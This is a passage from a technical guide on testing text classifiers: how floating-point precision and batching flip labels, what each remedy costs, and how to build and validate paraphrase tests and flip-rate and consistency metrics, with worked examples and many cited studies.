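where *p*₁ is the probability of the first class in one run, *q*₁ is its probability in the other run, and so on through the classes. The probabilities in each run sum to 1, so any probability that one class loses, others must gain. The factor of ½ keeps the formula from counting this amount twice. TV is therefore the total probability that moved between classes.

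No class can lose or gain more than TV. In the worst case, the top class loses TV and its closest rival gains all of it, which narrows the gap between them by 2 × TV. Therefore, if

margin > 2 × TV,

the top class stays ahead and the label cannot change.

Suppose the first run gives "refund" 0.55 and "other" 0.45, a margin of 0.10. The label stays the same if the total variation distance (TV) between the two runs is below half the margin, or 0.05. If the second run gives 0.52 and 0.48, TV is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, so the label doesn't change. If the second run gives 0.49 and 0.51, TV is 0.06 and the label changes to "other".

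With more than two classes, the label can stay the same after a larger change. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the first run and 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 in the second. The first run's margin is again 0.10 and TV is again 0.06, but the top class stays ahead because the probability it lost went to the third class instead of the second. The label cannot flip if the margin is above 2 × TV, but it may or may not flip if the margin is smaller.

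Kasa and colleagues checked the condition against 375 flips caused by changing the batch shape under bf16, and all of them had margins of at most 2 × TV. The math guarantees this, so it only confirms that the calculations were consistent. A more informative result is that 56.5% of the predictions with margins that small flipped.

TV is unknown until the second run, so a tester who wants to declare a label safe after one run needs an upper limit on TV from elsewhere. In the full-precision comparisons of batch shape, probabilities moved by less than 0.00001, so for two classes any margin above 0.00002 would have been enough. Under bf16, the largest shift was 0.567, so the margin would have to exceed twice that, or 1.134. No margin can be greater than 1, so a limit based on that worst case could not show that any label is safe.

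If a classifier uses a threshold other than 0.5, its label cannot change when the score is more than TV away from the threshold, because no probability can move by more than TV. Kasa and colleagues also tested decisions based on separate thresholds for each class. Changing from full precision to bf16 altered 3.1% of those decisions, and they report that these decisions changed more often than the top labels.

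Probabilities in the middle of the range tend to move the most. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times per setting, changing the other questions in the batch. They tested four models on four types of processor and measured how much the probability of each possible next token varied. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 varied very little. The raw scores varied by similar amounts throughout the range, so the difference must come from the softmax, the formula that converts raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, a small change *d* in the gap between the raw scores moves a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 0.99 moves by only 0.1. A confident prediction therefore moves less, and it also needs a larger change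 to flip.

### One pass or a long chain of tokens

A trained encoder computes its label in one pass through the network, as does a prompted language model that answers only "yes" or "no". A model that writes out its reasoning before answering needs a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in all the tokens written so far. If rounding changes one token, every later pass has a different input.

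Even a small chance of changing each token adds up over a long text. If rounding changes each token with probability *p*, the chance of at least one change in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.1%, a one-token answer changes 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning contain a change 63% of the time. Cooper and colleagues applied this formula to their measured margins and rounding errors. Their median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate, which is close given that the rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

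Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on a set of mathematics problems. They always chose the most probable token, and compared 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Under bf16, the text differed between setups for more than 90% of the problems, compared with only 2.2% under fp32. In one bf16 example, the most probable next token in one setup was "know", at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another setup it was "have", at 46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

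On a set of only 30 contest problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, but the standard deviation with fp32 was zero.

To compare generation with classification, Kasa and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each of three prompts twice, at batch sizes of 1 and 32. Under bf16, the two continuations of each prompt had diverged by the 14th token, and they differed in 91 to 119 of their 128 tokens. At full precision, they were identical.

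Different reasoning can still lead to the same label, as it usually did when Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o on navigation questions. If a classifier writes its reasoning first, the tester should therefore compare only the labels between replays. Fu and colleagues conclude that models with shorter answers are less likely to give different outputs for the same input, and suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could be enough to estimate this risk.

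Higher precision makes these changes rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two tokens' raw scores at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about 0.01%. Making the rounding error ten times smaller therefore makes changes about ten times rarer.

### A diagnostic order, and what each remedy costs

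The following steps separate the causes by changing one condition at a time.

1. **Repeat the text alone.** Run it several times by itself on the same machine. If the outputs differ, the batch is not to blame. Look for a changed prompt, random sampling, or a routine that adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish.
2. **Fix the batch.** Run the text alone and then in a batch of 32, padded to the same width both times, and repeat each run. If each setup agrees with itself but the two disagree, the batch size is affecting the result.
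3. **Fix the padding.** Keep the batch the same and change only the width. If a label flips or a score moves a lot, check how the model numbers its positions and where the program reads the answer.
4. **Raise the precision.** Repeat the comparison in fp32. If the difference nearly disappears, it came from rounding. If it stays large, the model is probably receiving a different input, so return to step 3.
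5. **Fix the quantization scale.** If the classifier uses 8-bit numbers, replace the other texts in the batch without changing its size or width. If the score moves, repeat the test with a scale set in advance.

With a hosted model, the shop can do only part of the first step, because the provider controls the batches and the hardware. The shop can measure the variation by sending the message repeatedly at different times, but it can't isolate the cause.

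Once the tester knows the cause, the remedy may be expensive, free or even profitable.

| Remedy | Measured result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Identical outputs at every batch size tested | 1.3 to 1.5 times the delay for large batches and almost none for single texts (Kasa and colleagues); 42 seconds instead of 26 for generated text (Thinking Machines Lab) |
| Positions counted from the first real token | No flips from padding | A gain of 2 to 2.5 times in texts processed per second, but the model must be trained this way (Kasa and colleagues) |
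| fp32 instead of bf16 | Texts that differed between setups fell from over 90% to 2.2% | Twice the memory and time (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Quantization scale fixed in advance | Other texts no longer affect the score | No loss of quality found (Kasa and colleagues) |

Batch-invariant routines also change the values the model computes. In one bf16 test, switching to them flipped 2 of 64 labels, so the shop would have to repeat its accuracy and paraphrase tests afterward.

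Counting positions from the first real token saves time because the software then has to pad each batch only to the length of its longest text. But applying this rule to a classifier trained with the old one lowered accuracy by up to 9.88 percentage points. Kasa and colleagues also made this switch in 15 classifiers built from the public GPT-2 model. Padding then changed only one label in 29,463, but this is weak evidence of success because five of the classifiers had started giving every text the same label.

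Other methods get most of the benefit of fp32 with fewer computing resources. Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32. It used 34% less memory than both storing and calculating in fp32. Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast's text still differed between GPU types on up to 0.51% of problems, because each type added numbers in a different order. Their system, ReproFuse, adds numbers in the same order on all three GPU types for the model's largest calculations. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, and the text differed on only one problem in all their tests.

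The shop could also keep the fast bf16 service and recheck only the doubtful cases. Kasa and colleagues tried this with a GPT-2 sentiment classifier, rerunning its low-margin predictions one at a time in fp32. They chose the margin cutoff on one set of texts and tested it on 1,274 others. Rechecking 22% of those texts caught all 44 labels on which the fast and fp32 runs disagreed. For decisions with a threshold of 0.8, rechecking the 4% of texts with scores closest to 0.8 caught 18 of 21 disagreements.

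## Writing paraphrases that keep the correct label

A paraphrase test is fair only if each paraphrase has the same correct label as its original. Keeping the meaning doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a tester rewrites "Give me my money back for the kettle" as "I would be grateful if you could return my money for the kettle". Both messages ask for a refund, so a classifier that detects refund requests should flag both. But a classifier that judges politeness should give them different labels, and it would be a mistake to count that difference as a failure.

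Whether an edit keeps the label therefore depends on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) notes that inserting random words usually doesn't change a text's topic but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to altered exam questions. They required each edit to preserve the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it.

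A paraphrase should keep the meaning of the original text as well as its label, so that only the wording can explain a change in the classifier's output. "I want a refund for the toaster" and "I want a refund for the kettle" have the same correct label but are different requests. If the classifier flags only one of them, it has made an error, but the error concerns the product rather than how the request is phrased.

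Some classifiers have to use wording as evidence. When Bianchi and colleagues ran customer reviews through an automatic paraphraser, a classifier that predicts the author's gender attributed more of them to men. The reviews still had the same authors, but the paraphraser may have removed clues to their gender. For a detector of machine-written text, the correct label itself arguably changes when a language model paraphrases a person's essay, because a machine wrote the new version.

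### Five ways to produce paraphrases

The table compares the usual methods. The ratings are rough, since much depends on the particular writer or tool.

| Method | Naturalness | Range | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | Wide, but writers fall into habits | High | Small changes of detail or emphasis |
| Synonym substitution | Often low | Narrow, because the sentence structure stays | Almost none | A synonym for the wrong sense of a word |
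| Syntactic rules | Fair | Narrow, because the vocabulary stays | Almost none once someone has written the rules | Clumsy or ungrammatical sentences |
| Back-translation | Fair to high | Moderate | Low | Lost detail or tone |
| Language models | High | Wide, if the instructions ask for variety | Low | Added or missing details, and a uniformly polished style |

Synonym substitution is unreliable, even though it changes few words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four widely used methods and found that a large fraction of their substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One cause is that the methods ignore word senses. A program that looks up "charge" may turn "a charge on my card" into "an accusation on my card". Many programs check for such errors by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word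 or sentence), but the paper found that invalid substitutes still get through.

Syntactic rules keep the words and rearrange the sentence, for example by turning "The courier broke the kettle" into "The kettle was broken by the courier". They can expose a classifier that is too sensitive to word order, but they can't expose the keyword rule, because the word "refund" stays in the message.

Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, notes that a more distant language makes the text drift further from the original. A tester can therefore control the strength of the paraphrase by choosing the language, but more drift also makes the original label more likely to be wrong.

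Language models have largely replaced people in writing paraphrases. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study using language models to paraphrase requests for classifiers that recognize what a user wants. This task is close to the shop's problem. ChatGPT's paraphrases were more diverse than the crowd workers', and classifiers trained on them were at least as robust. Diversity also helps in a test set, but it creates more chances to change the label.

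Clear instructions to the paraphrasing model can reduce the risk that a rewording changes the correct label. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prompted a model for five rewordings of each exam question that preserved the meaning and avoided negations. The answer options stayed in their original order, so only the question's phrasing changed. The prompts in *Same Question, Different Answers* encouraged either a neutral restructuring or a change of style, such as tone. Changing the tone of a factual question doesn't change its answer, but changing the tone of a text could change its correct label in a test of a politeness classifier.

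Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may also make a text easier by standardizing its language. The shop's real customers write in fragments, misspell words and bury the request under a complaint about the courier. If every paraphrase is a tidy sentence, the test will miss failures on messages like these. The tester can add some variety by finding unusually phrased refund requests in old messages and modeling new paraphrases on them.

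### Measuring how much the wording changed

A paraphrase that barely differs from its original is a weak test. Suppose 80 of 100 paraphrases are near-copies that keep every word the classifier relies on, and the classifier's label changes on none of them. If the label changes on half of the other 20, the overall flip rate is only 10%, although the classifier fails on half of the real rewordings.

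The usual way to find near-copies is to measure how many words the two texts share. If *A* is the set of distinct words in the original and *B* is the set in the paraphrase, their Jaccard overlap is

*J* = (words in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (words in *A* or *B* or both).

"I'd like a refund for the kettle" has seven distinct words, and "I want my money back for the kettle" has eight. They share "for", "the" and "kettle", so together they contain 7 + 8 − 3 = 12 distinct words, and the overlap is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. Only adding "please" to the original would have given an overlap of 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

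Studies measure word overlap with different formulas, so their thresholds aren't interchangeable. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used a Jaccard threshold of 0.75 to discard paraphrases with high overlap. The filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and requires a result below 0.8. One example published by Verma and colleagues is a pair of sentences about the cost of security at a G8 summit. Ignoring punctuation and the possessive ending, the original has 21 distinct words, the paraphrase has 19, and they share 17. The Jaccard overlap is 17 ÷ 23 = 0.74, which just passes. Dividing by the shorter text gives 17 ÷ 19 = 0.89, which fails the other filter.

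A paraphrase with low word overlap can still be an easy test. "Please refund me" and "Could I have a refund?" share one of seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.14, but the keyword rule flags both. If the tester suspects that the classifier relies on certain words, it is better to list those words and record which paraphrases still contain them.

High overlap doesn't guarantee an easy test either, because the measure ignores word order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" have an overlap of 1 but different meanings. An overlap filter would also discard most paraphrases that only rearrange a sentence, so the tester should apply the filter only to paraphrases that are supposed to change the vocabulary.

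### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to have people label the paraphrases under the same guidelines as the originals. The labellers should see one text at a time, in random order, without knowing what the classifier predicted or which texts are paraphrases. A labeller who sees both versions side by side can easily guess that the labels are supposed to match.

People also disagree about unchanged texts, so this check needs a baseline, just as the classifier test needs a replay. Suppose two labellers disagree on 4% of messages when both see the original, and on 5% when one sees the original and the other sees the paraphrase. Most of that 5% probably isn't caused by the paraphrasing. Messages that people disagree about before any rewording are poor test material because they have no clear correct label to preserve.

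In many published checks, people judge meaning instead. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, annotators judged whether the questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. Their agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. For factual questions, judging meaning is a reasonable substitute, since questions that ask the same thing have the same answer. But these pairs had already passed two automatic checks, so even careful filtering can leave several doubtful pairs in every hundred.

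Human checking is affordable for a moderately sized test set. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports paying native speakers $125 to $200 per batch of 200 sentence pairs. At that rate, checking 1,000 pairs once would cost $625 to $1,000.

Automatic checks take less work. A two-way entailment check runs a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, once in each direction. "I want a refund and an apology" implies "I want a refund", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a check in only one direction could miss the lost apology. *Same Question, Different Answers* required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. However, the checker is also a text classifier and can have the same weaknesses as the one being tested. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT were entailment classifiers, and many of them accepted sentences with the subject and object swapped.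 A checker with that flaw would approve paraphrases whose meaning had changed.

A tester can also ask a language model whether a paraphrase is valid. *SPARTA* (2025) found that such judges often accepted paraphrases that were too long or so abstract that they read like riddles. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and kept only paraphrases with a score of 5. They also used simple rules to discard paraphrases that changed capitalization or final punctuation, filtered out those too far from the original in meaning, and tested the improved procedure against human judgments. For the shop, the judge's instructions should define a refund request and ask whether the paraphrase changes the label, rather than whether it means the same as the original.

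### Estimating the judge's own errors

A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading because it doesn't measure how much of the finished test set is invalid. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate paraphrases change the label, and a judge accepts 30% of those and 95% of the rest. Its accuracy is 90%. It accepts 60 paraphrases that change the label and 760 that keep it, so 7.3% of the test set is invalid. If fewer of the 1,000 candidates changed the label, the same judge would produce a test set with a smaller invalid share.

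The tester doesn't know these numbers in advance but can estimate the last one directly by having people label a random sample of the accepted paraphrases. If they find seven invalid ones among 100, the estimate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. If they find none, the formula for replays with no label changes gives an upper limit of about 3%. The estimate matters because a flip on an invalid paraphrase may not be an error.

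A sample of the rejected paraphrases is also worth checking. In the example, the judge rejects 40 good ones. If those are the ones that change the wording most, the remaining test is easier than it should be.

The tester can spot an unreliable judge more quickly by planting examples with known answers. These can include contrast pairs such as "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund", which the judge should reject, and paraphrases that people have already approved, which it should accept. A judge that accepts the contrast pairs shouldn't be used, even if it scores well on ordinary paraphrases.

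People should mainly check the edits most likely to change the meaning. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit. For the riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words), three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited text kept all the crucial information. That standard suits exam questions, but a paraphrase could meet it and still change the tone.

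### When one model writes, judges and takes the test

Using the same model family to write the paraphrases, judge them and classify them can bias the result. The judge may miss the same subtle changes of meaning that the writer missed. The paraphrases may also be easier for the tested model to classify when a related model wrote them.

The most damaging overlap is between the judge and the classifier, because it can hide the failures the test was meant to find. Suppose both misread "I wouldn't say no to my money back" as a customer declining a refund. The judge will reject this paraphrase because it seems to change the label, so the test will leave out a case that the classifier would have failed.

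*Same Question, Different Answers* used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the paraphrases, and also tested it as one of 13 models. A different model checked entailment and people checked a sample, which reduces the risk from this overlap. A stricter validation with several judges left the conclusions unchanged.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and judge their paraphrases, and they warn that models may do well on such text because of a bias toward model-written language. Paraphrasing barely affected most of the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 0.38% on average under the most harmful type of paraphrase. But GPT-5, from the same developer as GPT-4o, had the largest drop, at 5.66%. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a shared developer, but it doesn't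 support the idea that related models always get an easier test.

The models that write and judge the paraphrases should come from different developers, and neither should be related to the classifier. If that is impossible, human reviewers should check more of the pairs, including those the judge rejected.

### How Verma and colleagues built PaRTE

PaRTE, which Verma and colleagues published in 2023 to test entailment classifiers, shows how many paraphrases careful filtering can remove. The researchers started with 2,400 sentence pairs from older test sets and used a small language model to write three paraphrases of every sentence.

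| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Generate three paraphrases of each sentence | 14,400 sentences |
| Discard near-copies (Jaccard threshold of 0.75) | 2,449 sentences |
| Have crowd workers check grammar and meaning | 1,350 sentences |
| Match them with their original pairs | 1,178 pairs of examples |
| Discard those whose correct label had changed | 1,126 pairs of examples |

The overlap filter removed 83% of the sentences, so without it most of the test would have been near-copies. Crowd workers then rated how closely each paraphrase matched its original, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that scored above 75. The workers also marked ungrammatical sentences. One paraphrase, for example, had turned "British servicemen detained" into "British servicemen detained by British servicemen detained". Grammar also mattered because errors in an earlier paraphrase dataset had given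 classifiers a clue to the correct label.

The last step showed that a paraphrase can pass a meaning check and still change the correct label. Among the paraphrases that had passed, the researchers manually identified 52 examples, about 4%, in which small differences changed whether the second sentence followed from the first. A test that relied only on the crowd workers' similarity scores would have kept these examples.

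On the finished set, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, changed its prediction on 8.0% of the examples. The rate was 9.5% for BERT, 10.1% for GPT-3 and 15% to 17% for two simpler models. Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, as in the repeated runs of Pinhanez and colleagues. BERT's accuracy was 72.1% on the originals and 72.6% on the paraphrases. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed its predictions slightly more often. Some of GPT-3's changes may have been replay noise, even though the researchers ran it at temperature zero.

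All these models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, but it produced a usable paraphrase for only 914 of the 2,400 original pairs. Sentences that are hard to paraphrase may also be hard to classify, and a test built this way will contain few of them.

### A tool that tests its own edits

If two studies both add "typos" but use different programs, their flip rates may not be comparable. Tran's perturber, a software tool, is meant to solve this by giving each type of edit a fixed definition. It offers 68 edits, from doubled spaces to complete paraphrases, and applies one at a time. Users can chain edits but must record the order, because it can change the result. Capitalizing each word and then removing the space turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

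In Tran's replays of the tool itself, all 63 edits that follow fixed rules produced identical output over 20 repeats with each of five seeds. The tool can run inside another program or as a web service, and the two versions produced byte-for-byte identical output in all 378 comparisons. These results don't cover the 16 edits that call a language model, which include all the paraphrases. To repeat a paraphrase test, a tester must save and reuse the paraphrases, because a second request may produce different ones.

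To test whether the edits preserve meaning, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B, a different and stronger model than the one that wrote the paraphrases, judge 313 pairs of texts. It judged the meaning to be the same in 67% of cases on average for edits meant to preserve it, compared with 15% for edits that deliberately changed the content. The rate was 100% for layout changes and equivalent spellings of dates and abbreviations, and 74% for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The checks also revealed two faults in the tool, which Tran fixed.

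A judge could get a high score by approving any two texts that look alike. To check for this, Tran also measured edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The median was 0.13 for character-level edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judge often approved texts that differed substantially. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the judge's verdicts, but this overstates their independence. The correlation was −0.37, which suggests that the judge was somewhat less likely to approve texts that had changed more.

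The scores are only a demonstration, because the tool's test collection contained six texts. One published example also raises doubts about the judge. An edit changed "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labeled the two as having the same meaning. The paper prints only the start of the new question, but probably no ending would make that label correct.

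### Edits that change more than the wording

An edit that keeps the meaning and the correct label may still change several features at once. Kirichenko (2026) encountered this problem in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* while testing a classifier that detects machine-written Russian text. Kirichenko edited 60 documents in ten ways and ran each edited document through several versions of the classifier, giving 464 results per edit. Shortening the texts by 24% flipped the classifier's label in 4 of the 464 results, and lengthening them by 25% flipped it in 109.

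The editing program split each text into sentences and rejoined them with single spaces, which removed most of the paragraph breaks. The median loss was 83.5% of paragraphs in the shortened texts and 75.6% in the lengthened ones. Because the edits changed both length and paragraphing, the flips don't establish that the classifier is sensitive to added length. The lost paragraph breaks can't explain the difference between the two edits either, since shortening removed more of them but caused far fewer flips.

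Kirichenko traced the difference to a third change, in which the program lengthened texts by repeating some sentences word for word. One of the classifier's inputs measures how much the similarity between a text's neighbouring sentences varies. Identical neighbours have a similarity of 1.0, compared with a typical value of about 0.5, so the repetition raised this measure in all 60 documents. Higher values were more common in human texts in the training data, and all 109 flips went from "machine" to "human". The test therefore mostly measured the effect of repetition rather than length.

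Kirichenko then designed an edit to change only a text's length. It shortened the text by about a fifth, kept every paragraph break and repeated nothing. Before running the classifier, Kirichenko checked whether the edit raised the similarity measure. The measure rose in 30 documents, ten of them by a large amount, and fell in the other 30. The median rise was tiny but broke a rule set in advance. Kirichenko abandoned the edit rather than loosen the rule, so the effect of length alone remains unknown. The even split between rises and falls suggests that the rule was too strict for such a noisy feature, and Kirichenko recommends testing such rules on a separate set of documents first.

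An edit can even flip a label without changing any visible words. In one document, Kirichenko removed only the markers for bold type. The program that prepares texts for the classifier strips these markers, so the text was identical before and after, at 14,485 characters. But the program also uses bold type to recognize headings, so some headings became ordinary prose, and the count of bold passages fell from 76 to zero. The probability that the text was machine-written dropped from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that scored it. The tester has to compare the exact inputs that reach the classifier after all the preparation steps, because comparing the two texts would not have revealed the cause.

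### Single-factor edits and control rewrites

A single-factor edit changes only one feature of a message. If the tester wants to know whether the shop's classifier depends on the word "refund", the best edit replaces that word and keeps everything else, including punctuation, capitalization and line breaks. Another edit can change the word order but keep the vocabulary. Before looking at any labels, the tester should measure how each edit affected length, paragraph count and layout, since editing programs often have side effects.

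A complete rewrite by a language model can't meet this standard, because it changes many features at once. It may also leave traces of its own. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which classifiers had to distinguish original paragraphs from machine-paraphrased ones. When the paraphrases came from a model whose output the classifiers hadn't been trained on, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed paraphrases and false alarms, was 72.75%. The score is modest and the experiment used models of BERT's generation, but the result suggests that different paraphrasing tools leave some of the same traces. The shop's classifier might react to such traces instead of the missing word.

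A control rewrite shows whether the classifier's label changes because the word "refund" was removed or because of something else in the rewriting. The tester asks the same tool to rewrite each message twice, with instructions that differ only in whether "refund" must stay. For "I'd like a refund for the kettle", the control might be "Could I get a refund for the kettle?" and the test version "Could I get my money back for the kettle?" Both have the same tone and structure. If the label changes for 3% of the controls and 15% of the test versions, the extra 12 percentage points come from removing the word. If it changes for 15% of both, the cause is something the two rewrites share, such as the tool's style.

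The same idea works for mechanical edits. Kirichenko's editing program could have produced a control by splitting each text into sentences and rejoining them. That version would lose its paragraph breaks but keep its length and all its sentences, so any flips would show the effect of the lost breaks. An untouched copy of the text can't serve as this control because it skips the steps that cause the side effects.

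## Measuring how often rewording changes the label

The tester runs the classifier on every original and every paraphrase, then summarizes the labels in a few numbers. In an invented example, the shop picks 400 messages at random and prepares five paraphrases of each, which gives 2,000 original-paraphrase pairs. The classifier's label changes in 120 of them. These flips all come from 60 messages, with two in each.

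The flip rate is the share of pairs whose labels differ, here 120 ÷ 2,000 = 6.0%. It estimates the chance that one typical rewording changes the label. The any-flip rate is the share of originals with at least one flip, here 60 ÷ 400 = 15%. Neither rate guarantees anything about the worst possible rewording.

The score range is the highest score in a paraphrase set minus the lowest. Suppose one of the 60 messages scores 0.62 and its paraphrases score 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.44. The range is 0.27, and with a threshold of 0.5 the last two paraphrases flip the label. Another message's scores might run from 0.52 to 0.97. None of its paraphrases flip the label, but the classifier is even more sensitive to its wording, with a range of 0.45. If the shop later raised the threshold to 0.8, that message and its paraphrases would no longer all get the same label.

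Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) introduced paraphrastic consistency in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* It is the probability that a classifier gets two wordings of the same text both right or both wrong. With two possible labels, this is the probability that both wordings get the same label. In each of the shop's 60 affected messages, four of the six wordings get one label and two get the other, so 8 of the 15 possible pairs disagree. Over all 400 messages, the average disagreement is 60/400 × 8/15 = 8%, so the consistency is 92%. This is lower than the 94% of original-paraphrase pairs without a flip because it also compares the paraphrases with one another.

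### More paraphrases find more flips

If each paraphrase independently has a 6% chance of flipping the label, the chance that at least one of *k* paraphrases flips it is 1 − 0.94^*k*.

| Paraphrases per message | Expected any-flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |

The classifier is equally sensitive in every row, so an any-flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of paraphrases. The shop's rate is 15% rather than 27% because its flips cluster in a few messages.

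To compare its result with a test that used fewer paraphrases, the shop can calculate the any-flip rate it would have found with that smaller number. If it had used only two of its five paraphrases, chosen at random, a message with two flips would have kept at least one flip 70% of the time. The any-flip rate would then have been 0.70 × 15% = 10.5%. Score ranges also depend on the number of paraphrases, because adding one can widen a range but never narrow it.

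Measures that require success on every wording can exaggerate differences in robustness between models. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine language models whether mathematical statements were true, using several equivalent wordings of each theorem. They counted a theorem as a success only if the model was right on every wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86% and succeeded on 50% of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 had an accuracy of 96.4% and succeeded on 82%. If errors were independent across six wordings, those accuracies alone would give success rates of 0.86⁶ = 40% and 0.964⁶ = 80%. Most of the gap between the models therefore comes from a modest difference in accuracy, compounded over several wordings.

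The kind of paraphrase matters as well as the number. When Thomas and Thomas reversed a comparison, such as changing "√*x* ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √*x*", Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of the paraphrases and GPT-4o on none. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed on 10% and Claude on 6% to 8%. The mix of paraphrases in a benchmark can therefore affect which model scores better. The shop should report a flip rate for each kind of edit next to the overall rate.

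### Separating the effect of phrasing from the difficulty of the problem

A wrong answer can mean that a problem is too hard for the classifier, or only that this wording of it was unlucky. Srikanth and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the variation in correctness comes from each source. Let θ be the share of one problem's wordings that the classifier gets right. Two wordings chosen at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)², so

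consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)].

The term θ(1 − θ) is the variance of correctness within one problem. It is zero if the classifier gets all the wordings right or all of them wrong, and largest if it gets half of them right. With an overall accuracy of *A*, the total variance is *A*(1 − *A*), and it splits into two parts:

*A*(1 − *A*) = average of [θ(1 − θ)] + variance of θ.

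The first part measures variation among wordings of the same problem, so it comes from phrasing. The second part comes from differences between problems, such as difficulty.

Three hypothetical classifiers illustrate the split. Each has an accuracy of 80%, so its total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Pattern of right answers | Consistency | Share of variance due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording of 80% of the problems, no wording of the rest | 100% | 0% |
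| Every wording of 60% of the problems, half the wordings of the rest | 80% | 62.5% |
| Four out of five wordings of every problem | 68% | 100% |

The share of variance can be misread as a share of errors. In the middle row, every error occurs on a problem that the classifier gets right under some other wording, yet phrasing accounts for only 62.5% of the variance. The chance that a different wording would have corrected an error is a more direct measure. It equals the average of θ(1 − θ) divided by the error rate, which is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50% in the middle row.

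Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency in real classifiers using 1,000 problems, 250 from each of four datasets. In the three "defeasible" datasets, the classifier judges whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it less likely that a bowler is getting a strike. In the "abductive" dataset, the classifier chooses the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. The researchers selected both easy and hard problems, including some on which a RoBERTa classifier was confidently right, some on which it was unsure and some on which it was confidently wrong.

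Crowd workers rewrote the new sentence or the two explanations and left the rest of the problem unchanged. As they typed, the writing tool showed how much their wording overlapped with the original, to encourage variety. One researcher then checked every paraphrase, leaving 7,782, or about eight per problem. On a sample of 100, four people agreed well about which paraphrases were valid (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

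The table gives results for one of the defeasible datasets, corrected for the researchers' choice of problems. The last two columns follow from the first two by the formulas above.

| Classifier | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Variance due to phrasing | Errors another wording would correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% | 20% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% | 33% |
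| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% | 12% |

RoBERTa was the most accurate, but a different wording would have corrected about a third of its errors. GPT-3 Curie was nearly as consistent, but its accuracy was close to chance. On the abductive problems, the bag-of-words classifier was 100% consistent but only 52.4% accurate, the result expected from a classifier that always chose the same option.

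RoBERTa models pretrained on more text were both more accurate and more consistent. Training on more examples of the task raised accuracy but lowered consistency. Models trained on 5% of the examples or fewer gave the same answer to every problem, so they were perfectly consistent but right about half the time. As the models learned to distinguish between problems, their answers also began to change with the wording.

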